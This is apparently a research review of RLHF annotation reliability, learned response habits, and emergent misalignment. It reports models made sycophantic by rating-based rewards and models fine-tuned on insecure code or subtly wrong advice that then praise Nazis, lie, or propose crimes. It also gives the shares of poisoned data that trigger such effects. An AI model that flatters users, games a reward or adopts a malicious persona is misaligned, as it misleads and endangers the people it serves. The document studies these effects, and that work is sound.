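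An agreement rate of 68% may sound alarming, but it doesn't mean that 32% of labels are wrong. Suppose each person has a usual favourite and chooses it 80% of the time. Two independent choices will then match with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

So the result corresponds to about 20% of labels being reversed at random, or fewer if some people changed their answer to "about the same", which counted as a mismatch. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, randomly reversing 20% of labels made the trained models worse, but they were still better than before training. The 20% is a rough estimate because the retest involved only ten people.

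People seem more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two answers were. When they repeated 24 ratings for each of three kinds of similarity, every new rating was within one point of the original. This test is more lenient than the one for preferences, because a one-point change on a preference scale could turn "slightly better" into "about the same".

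Pooling choices from many people can remove most of the instability. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured preferences about how advertisements appear in chatbot answers. It repeatedly split its data into random halves, which gave nearly the same overall preferences, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. But participants in both halves saw the answers in the same format, so an effect of the format would appear in both. High reliability therefore shows that the result is repeatable, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the same answers if the question were put differently.

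### When unstable answers lean one way

Two pairs of prompts in *PluriHarms* show why it matters whether annotators' inconsistent scores shift in the same direction. About 24% of annotators gave the two reactor prompts scores more than 30 points apart, and 22% did so for two prompts about finding security weaknesses in an app. The average scores for the security prompts differed by only 1.1 points, because individual scores shifted in both directions, while the averages for the reactor prompts differed by 14.9 points. Averaging more people's answers would remove most of the instability in the security scores but would leave the gap between the reactor prompts.

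Ghafouri and colleagues found that the half of annotators with less consistent ratings scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. If inconsistent ratings tend to be more permissive, including them makes the combined labels more permissive.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that 18.6% of majority verdicts changed without the less consistent annotators, but this figure may be too high. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 verdicts, which would be 11.3% of the 150 prompts. Using only the less consistent half changed another 11. Together, these changes make 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both tests. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is removed, which would be a useful comparison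 for prompts near the dividing line.

There is a bigger problem with how they define consistency here. For each annotator, they compare the spread of ratings within a theme, such as child safety, with the spread in random groups of that annotator's ratings:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random group of the same size}}$$

A ratio near 1 has been interpreted as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Suppose two people rate four prompts about children and four about finance, and two prompts on each theme are dangerous. The first person rates every prompt about children 90 and every prompt about finance 10, which gives a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. The second rates every dangerous prompt 90 and every harmless one 10. These judgements are much better, but their ratio is slightly above 1.

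The measure can therefore rate people who judge by topic as more consistent than people who judge the request. This could explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter, since someone who judges by topic will give high scores even to mild questions about alarming subjects. *PluriHarms* is designed to include requests of varying harm on similar subjects, so the 13-point difference is weak evidence that people without settled views are more permissive.

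Neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted the ratio well, so developers could not easily use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, even if that were desirable.

### Whether consistency shows validity

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency can't prove a label valid. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every retest. It is also doubtful that inconsistency proves a label invalid, because people with real values can be torn or change their minds after thinking harder. In VariErr, for instance, annotators who rejected their earlier reasons were often correcting a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for unsettled genuine preferences, but a pair of scores can't reliably distinguish these from preferences made up on the spot.

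*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth at least twice between two answers were more likely to disagree with others, which suggests indecision. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. These annotators may not have held their preferences firmly, or they may have forgotten what they chose.

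Careless work could instead explain these differences in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that *PluriHarms* excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators distinguished well between clear cases. Scores for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives partly support this reply. Only 5% of annotators scored the two more than 30 points apart, compared with 22–24% for the reactor and security prompts. But nearly everyone scored the Goldman Sachs questions close to zero, which made careless mistakes harder to detect.

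A more practical objection is that models trained with RLHF work well. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that invalid labels may be harmless in ordinary use, that models may learn the right patterns despite them, or that people's evaluations of the models may share the same faults. They have not tested which is true, and they acknowledge that filtering or reweighting labels may not improve a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that training reward models on unstable labels caused no visible change in standard metrics. The labels may have done little damage, or the metrics may not have detected it.

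### Three roles for annotators

Whether an unstable answer is an error also depends on the annotator's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three, which researchers often mix without saying so.

Annotators may serve as an extension of the developers, judging as the developers would if they had time. Coyne puts OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers also tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. When annotators have this role, a label that differs from the developers' judgement is an error, and the developers can overrule it.

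Annotators may instead provide evidence about a fact or about a community's views. If the question is factual, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct, a label that gets the fact wrong is an error. But when the question is whether people find a song's lyrics offensive, a dissenting answer can accurately report one person's view. Researchers would misjudge the community's views if they recruited an unrepresentative group or discarded the minority's answers as noise.

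Finally, annotators may have authority to decide what a model should do, like members of a small legislature. Coyne suggests this role for political questions on which reasonable people disagree. The annotators would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developers would have to commit to following their decisions. Crowdsourced annotation rarely meets either condition at present.

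| Role | When a label is an error | What a non-attitude means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developers | It differs from what they would choose | The annotator is guessing at the developers' view |
| Evidence about a fact | It is false | The label is not useful evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | It misreports the person's view, or the sample misrepresents the community | Some people have no view, which the data should record |
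| Authority | It fails to record the person's decision | The decision may be poor but can still count |

Coyne classifies the role of HH-RLHF's annotators as evidence, because Anthropic left its terms undefined and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of crowds. But Anthropic also discussed hard cases with the crowd workers in a shared channel, which could have moved their answers towards the researchers' own, so the dataset does not fit neatly into one role. Coyne thinks unclear roles may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, since one may be guessing at company policy while another gives a personal opinion.

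Annotators' roles also affect what developers may do about the 13-point difference in *PluriHarms*. If annotators are applying the developers' standard, removing those who apply it unreliably is ordinary quality control. If they are reporting public opinion, removing the unreliable ones could make the public look stricter than it is. If they have authority over the result, removing the unreliable ones denies them a vote, even if some would have voted differently a week later.

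## Response habits that models learn from human feedback

Annotators with firm preferences can still teach a model habits that its developers never intended. Many people prefer answers that are longer, use bulleted lists or agree with them, and a model trained on their choices may learn to write that way. Agreeing with users has more to do with values than using lists does, because a model that tends to tell users they are right may also do so when they ask whether they treated someone badly.

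An unintended preference isn't necessarily an error. An annotator told only to choose the better answer is free to choose the one with bullet points. A useful test is whether the annotator would stand by the choice on reflection. Someone who preferred a numbered recipe to a paragraph would probably say that the numbers make it easier to follow. But if an annotator chose a wrong answer because its bold type looked authoritative, they would probably take the choice back, so that label is closer to a systematic error. The studies below did not ask annotators to reconsider, so applying the test usually involves some guesswork.

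The evidence also comes from different stages of training. A feature of answers may predict which ones people choose without the reward model learning to score answers with that feature higher, and the reward model may score them higher without much effect on what the trained model writes.

### Finding tastes automatically

Researchers usually pick a response feature they suspect people prefer, such as length, and test it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used software to propose the features instead, and applied the same procedure to each of seven preference datasets.

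1. Turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few active features, then learns 32 features of these differences. On average, four are active for any one pair. The network never sees which answer people chose.
2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and have it name the difference, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that name to 300 other pairs. If its judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature, discard the feature.
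3. Test whether each remaining feature predicts the label when the difference in length is held constant:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bz + c\ell)}}$$

Here $z$ is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $b$ measures the effect of the feature. Movva and colleagues convert $b$ into the change in A's win rate between pairs where B has more of the feature and pairs where A does. An effect of −31 points means that, at equal length, the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other answer wins about 65.5%.

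| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
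| Community Alignment | Uses prose, not lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

These effects are correlations, so people may have been responding to something that tends to accompany the feature. The features also explain some datasets much better than others. On LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots, predictions based on them achieve 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF the figure is only 30%, so the features leave out most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset.

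### What a dataset can measure

The first two steps find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, which are the ways the answers in a dataset differ. Only the third step uses the labels. It finds expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict annotators' choices. If both answers to every question about marriage take a secular view, no number of labels will show whether annotators would have preferred a religious one.

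PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but measure different things. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so annotators could choose, for example, between a luxury and a budget recommendation.

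The result for sustainability shows how a reward model could learn the wrong lesson from a sincere preference. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. About 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so they probably weren't hostile to environmentalism. They just wanted advice about clothes, and would presumably stand by their choice. A reward model could still learn that mentioning the environment is bad and apply this to questions about energy policy. Movva and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test whether it happens.

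### Conflicting labels on refusals

LMArena's users strongly dislike refusals, whereas the annotators of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset dislike answers that engage with violent or illegal requests. An LMArena user writes a request and usually wants it fulfilled, while the HH-RLHF annotators were looking for harmful answers. Both sets of labels may be sincere, but developers commonly mix the datasets and so train on conflicting labels about when to refuse.

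To test whether a reward model learns LMArena voters' dislike of refusals, Movva and colleagues trained a small one on those votes. It answered 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 correctly, while guessing would give 25%. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose by 37 percentage points to 46.2%, with no detectable loss on other subjects.

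Because only the labels changed, this is good evidence that the reward model had learned from the votes to give refusals lower scores. It doesn't show how a chatbot trained with that reward model would behave, but Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on LMArena data made models less safe.

The experiment also doesn't show that the original votes were mistakes. In one of the pairs presented as unsafe, a user asked for an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who calls the memory of the others "juicy". One model wrote it and the other refused. The user chose the interview and would very likely choose it again on reflection. Swapping that label doesn't correct an error but replaces the user's standard with the developer's, which may be right for a public product.

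### Length

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred answers on LMArena averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In a different dataset, judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. Longer answers often contain more information, so these figures alone don't show that judges prefer length itself.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of length in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having a language model rewrite answers with redundant phrases but few other changes. Reward models scored the padded version higher 60.1% of the time. The team made similar pairs for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models had evidently learned to reward some features that people did not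 favour when they saw them in isolation.

Training also changes the length of a model's responses. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Singhal and others, in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Part of that apparent improvement may reflect the evaluators' preference for length, since GPT-4 also favours longer responses when it acts as a judge.

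In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one test, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method raised the same model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 and kept the average length at 1,178 tokens, so the model did not need longer answers to improve. These results don't show whether particular labels caused the reward model to favour longer answers.

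### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues tested how labels that favour formatting affect the trained model. They removed every pair containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except for the formatting, and labelled the formatted one as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred formatted answers in new pairs of this kind.

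| Biased pairs added | List preferred | Bold type preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The whole dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is about 500 pairs or fewer. That is a remarkably small number, but the test makes the habit easy to learn. The added labels all point the same way, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicts them. Real labels are more mixed. In a sample of reward-model training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers had a list-like structure, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. (They describe the choices as human, though the collection also contains pairs that models labelled.)

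Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to train Llama 3 8B. Direct preference optimisation made the model use more bold type and lists, especially when the reward model was trained on biased pairs. In a second experiment, methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers during training increased this formatting more than a single round did. But even the reward model trained without any formatted pairs led to more bold type and lists. The starting model already used a lot of formatting, and that reward model gave slightly higher scores to bold type, so biased labels can't be the only source.

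Many annotators would probably endorse this taste, but not all. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, even though annotators overall strongly favour lists. For that minority, the trained habit reflects the majority's preference rather than their own.

### Confidence

People often choose the more confident answer. In HH-RLHF, answers that give advice directly win more often than those that ask a clarifying question (+7 points), and LMArena's users mark down cautious, noncommittal answers (−21 points). This preference makes sense when the cautious answer is evasive, but PRISM's annotators, who discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, disliked both definite opinions and refusals to take any position.

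A reward model can't easily distinguish justified confidence from bluffing, so it might learn to penalise all uncertainty. Movva and colleagues say this would fit an earlier finding by Zhou and others that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. But Lamparth, Fein and colleagues later trained a small Llama model against a modern reward model and found that the Llama model's expressed confidence did not change (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026).

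Confidence rose only when Lamparth and colleagues added a penalty for length. The model's answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The researchers conclude that when training can no longer raise the reward through length, it exploits a related feature instead. A simpler explanation might account for some of this, since a very short answer has little room for caveats or reasoning. Under either explanation, annotators' preference for confidence did not directly produce the overconfidence, which appeared after developers corrected the model's habit of writing long answers.

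### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It includes both praise and agreement with a false belief, and people respond to the two differently.

The best-known evidence about labels is a 2023 analysis by Sharma and others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) summarises its finding that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The cause of this correlation is uncertain. Annotators may reward an answer for being supportive, or they may share the user's misconception and think the answer is right. In the second case, they might well change their choice if someone showed them the facts.

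Open flattery seems less attractive to raters, at least when it is aimed at someone else. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested answers that gushed about the user's "insightful question", and raters who had not asked the questions themselves preferred these answers only about half the time. Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters favour sycophantic answers more when they wrote the prompt themselves, as happens on LMArena, but they haven't tested this.

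They also suggest that feedback from models or written rules could avoid annotators' biases. But the language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges preferred the flattering answer 75–85% of the time, which gives some reason for caution.

Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes sycophancy worse. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief in a share $s$ of its answers, and the reward model scores agreeing answers higher than correcting ones by an average of $g$. When the penalty β for departing from the starting model is large, training changes the share by approximately

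$$\frac{s(1-s)\,g}{\beta}$$

(The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) If annotators prefer the agreeing answer only 52.5% of the time, the gap $g$ is 0.1. A model that starts by agreeing 20% of the time will then agree 1.6 percentage points more often at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the approximation no longer holds, but if all agreeing answers have the same score, the exact solution is that the share doubles to 40%. A model that starts at 1% would reach only 2.7% at the same β. A model that knows the right answer and sticks to it is therefore considerably protected, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

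A majority for agreement in most comparisons isn't enough to produce a positive gap. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it by 95 to 5 in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. The average log-odds are

$$\frac{9 \times 0.20 - 2.94}{10} \approx -0.11$$

so a reward model that fits these votes would score corrections higher on average.

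Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. Corrections had the higher average score for most prompts, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30–40%, where training on these scores would reinforce the mistake.

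The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its supervised counterpart. This evidence covers both what reward models favour and how that changes the answers users see, but the connection to annotators still rests on the theory and the 2023 correlation, because the team did not test it by altering labels and retraining a reward model.

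### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

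The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The person who rates the answer is the one who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues consider this the situation most likely to reward agreement.

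The case is the clearest example of changed behaviour in a widely used product, but the evidence for what caused the change is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it made several changes at once, including to how the model used memory and recent data. It did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the user ratings.

The episode also comes close to testing whether people would stand by their ratings on reflection. The small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, and the company's automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.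 Ratings of single answers capture only how much people enjoy each one, and people may enjoy flattering answers without wanting a flatterer as an adviser.

### "Delve" and other overused words

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more than people do. A popular explanation is that annotators prefer answers containing them. The linguist Tom Juzek and the philosopher Zina Ward tested this explanation in two experiments, and neither experiment showed that people like "delve".

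*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) asked 201 people in India to compare scientific abstracts with and without 21 overused words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. They showed no significant preference between versions of the other abstracts. The participants may already have associated "delve" with AI, and forcing ChatGPT to include particular words may have made some abstracts worse. The study also found no sign that the words are especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against the theory that annotators in countries such as Nigeria passed on their own vocabulary.

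Juzek and Ward (2025) improved the method in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had two versions of Llama 3.2, from before and after post-training, continue thousands of medical abstracts. The post-trained version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often. They then chose pairs of abstracts in which one contained many of the words that had become more frequent and the other contained few, leaving out "delve" and other notorious examples. Participants from Africa and Asia preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

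Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from only about 213 people. A second analysis accounts for differences among people and among abstracts, but its published significance test compares the rate with zero, not with 50%. The figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above an even split, which is weak evidence of any preference.

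Even if a preference of this size is real, it would not explain every increase. At β = 0.1, training on a 52.4% majority could multiply the original odds by roughly 2.6, which might account for a modest increase in many words. But when one abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, so training on labels like theirs should have made the word rarer. The comparison of the two Llama versions clearly shows that behaviour changed after post-training, but post-training also includes imitating example answers, and the study did not test a reward model.

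OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a specific reward. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage that personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The company doesn't say whether human labels shaped this reward, so the case is better evidence of how rewards affect models than of what annotators prefer.

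The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI later found many answers about these creatures among the examples used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

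## From wrong answers in training data to broad changes in conduct

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the personality that was rewarded for it, but that habit is hardly a value. Supporting premise 4 requires evidence that faults in one narrow part of the data can change how a model answers unrelated questions about what is good or acceptable. The best such evidence comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and others published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its new training data contained only code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

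### The insecure code experiment

The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and answers below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence count as misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. But Betley and others had picked these eight questions because they brought out interesting behaviour, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

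*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains how two control datasets help to identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither produced broad misalignment. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile elsewhere. In the original dataset, users had not asked for flawed code and were not warned about it, so the answers looked like sabotage.

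Stated intent did not remove the effect completely. When Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the teaching version, it was still almost never misaligned on the ordinary questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the teaching requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same rewording had almost no effect on GPT-4o, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

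The original result is also less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models only the two largest instruction-tuned ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs.

### Wrong advice about health, law and cars

Wrong advice has a stronger effect than insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer in any of the eight subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When a model trained on bad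 advice about cars was asked for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Training on subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain this, because models trained on obviously wrong answers often gave absurd replies, which were counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

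Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. This caused misalignment too, especially in a version of the model without safety training. The result matters for preference data because a reward is only a number, so the model was not copying sinister phrasing from examples written by another model.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in four smaller open models. After training on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, the models gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of the test questions. After training on good answers, the rate never exceeded 0.42%.

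However, the size of the effect varies greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. The average change, as a share of the largest possible increase, was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma and Qwen are the newest models in the study, but this doesn't prove that newer models resist the effect. The training method changed only some of Qwen's components, and Ministral also lost general ability, which may have inflated its score.

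On average across the eight models, training on insecure code led to no misaligned answers to the eight usual questions, though it increased discrimination. Domingues and colleagues used a tenth of Vetter and colleagues' learning rate, so their training may have changed the models too little to reproduce the original effect.

### The kind of speaker who would write the data

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes the model more likely to imitate the kinds of speaker who would give it. These speakers have views on money, power and other people, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

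A simplified calculation shows why consistency would matter. Suppose an honest adviser is wrong 5% of the time and a malicious one 95%. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is malicious by 19, and each right answer divides them by 19. A dataset of only wrong answers is therefore overwhelming evidence of malice, but if only 10% are wrong, the adviser is almost certainly honest. If the user asked for the flawed code, an honest adviser would write it too, so the code is only weak evidence of malice. Training adjusts a model's weights instead of choosing between two advisers, but the calculation fits both the original result and the teaching control.

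Evidence from inside the models supports this account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to describe GPT-4o's internal activity in terms of 2.1 million features. They found the 1,000 features that became most active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened each one to test its effect. Ten strongly influenced misalignment. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is activated in ordinary text by quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others are activated by sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

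Vetter and colleagues repeated this in their four models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no such effect in the three models where the team tested it. In a similar comparison in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a persona direction produced up to 20% misaligned answers, while random directions of equal strength produced none.

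Anthropic's persona vectors are a simpler tool for the same purpose. As Lambert explains, researchers start with a description of a trait, then average the model's internal activity separately over answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector. Researchers can add the vector to strengthen the trait, subtract it to weaken the trait, or track it during training to look for unwanted changes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Anthropic work as showing that narrow fine-tuning causes broad shifts in persona, which could account for emergent misalignment.

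These experiments show that the features can cause misaligned answers. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning produces such answers mainly through these features, because strengthening a feature directly may push a model into a state that training never reaches. In Vetter and colleagues' models, the features that training increased most did not have the strongest effects.

### Similarity, overtraining and other explanations

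Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. They compared each test question with the training data, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The more a question resembled the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because it comes from the layer of each model where the relationship was strongest and from averages over groups of prompts, but the pattern also appeared in many other layers.

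They also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment depends on the training data. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code increased them to 15.3%. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, with the same content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

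This is good evidence against a single evil character taking over the whole model, but less of a problem for the idea that a model learns several personas and uses them in different contexts. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different features, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. The practical lesson for premise 4 is that faults spread most to questions that resemble the faulty data.

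Schreiber and Goldstein blame overtraining. The open models that became misaligned had developed an average of 93% of the insecure coding skill before their misalignment became detectable, so stopping early could avoid most of the harm. But they counted a model as safe when its answers did not differ significantly from those of a model trained on secure code, so they could have missed a small change. Early stopping is also harder to apply to accidental errors, because a developer who doesn't know about them has no reason to check when they start to affect the model's behaviour.

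### How much wrong data it takes

Researchers have also mixed wrong answers with good ones. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. Broad misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75% for insecure code. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4o, in which noticeable moral effects appeared in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations rather than with secure code.

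| Wrong data | Mixed with | Model | Share wrong when broad effects appeared | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | GPT-4o | 25% | Wang and colleagues |
| Insecure code | Secure code | GPT-4o | 75% | Wang and colleagues |
| Wrong finance, health or legal advice | Correct advice on the same subject | GPT-4o | Over 75% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Wrong code | Correct code | GPT-4o | No effect up to 90% | Ouyang and colleagues |
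| Insecure code | Helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% misaligned answers up to 90% | Dubiński and colleagues |

Ouyang and colleagues, two of whom work for a data vendor, draw a much more alarming conclusion than their results support. They write that even 10% incorrect data causes a dramatic loss of safety, but in their results section they call the effect of 10–25% insignificant. Their test may also have missed some misalignment, because they set the models to always give their most likely answer, which would hide a tendency to give a harmful answer in, say, one reply out of twenty.

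A model can also do well on the usual questions and still give misaligned answers when prompts resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues told their models to format answers as a Python string, which made the questions look slightly like the code in the training data. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code. The models had apparently learned to behave well in conversation but badly around code. That distinction would be harder to learn when the good examples are also code, which may be why Wang and colleagues found misalignment on ordinary questions with 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues found almost none with 90%.

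The same thing happened with recipes. In one dataset, the 20% of recipes that were for fish contained poison, and the rest were harmless. After training on this dataset, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Adding good data later greatly reduces misalignment. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained on 10,000 helpful conversations and could still detect it when they used the Python format, but in only 0.41% of answers.

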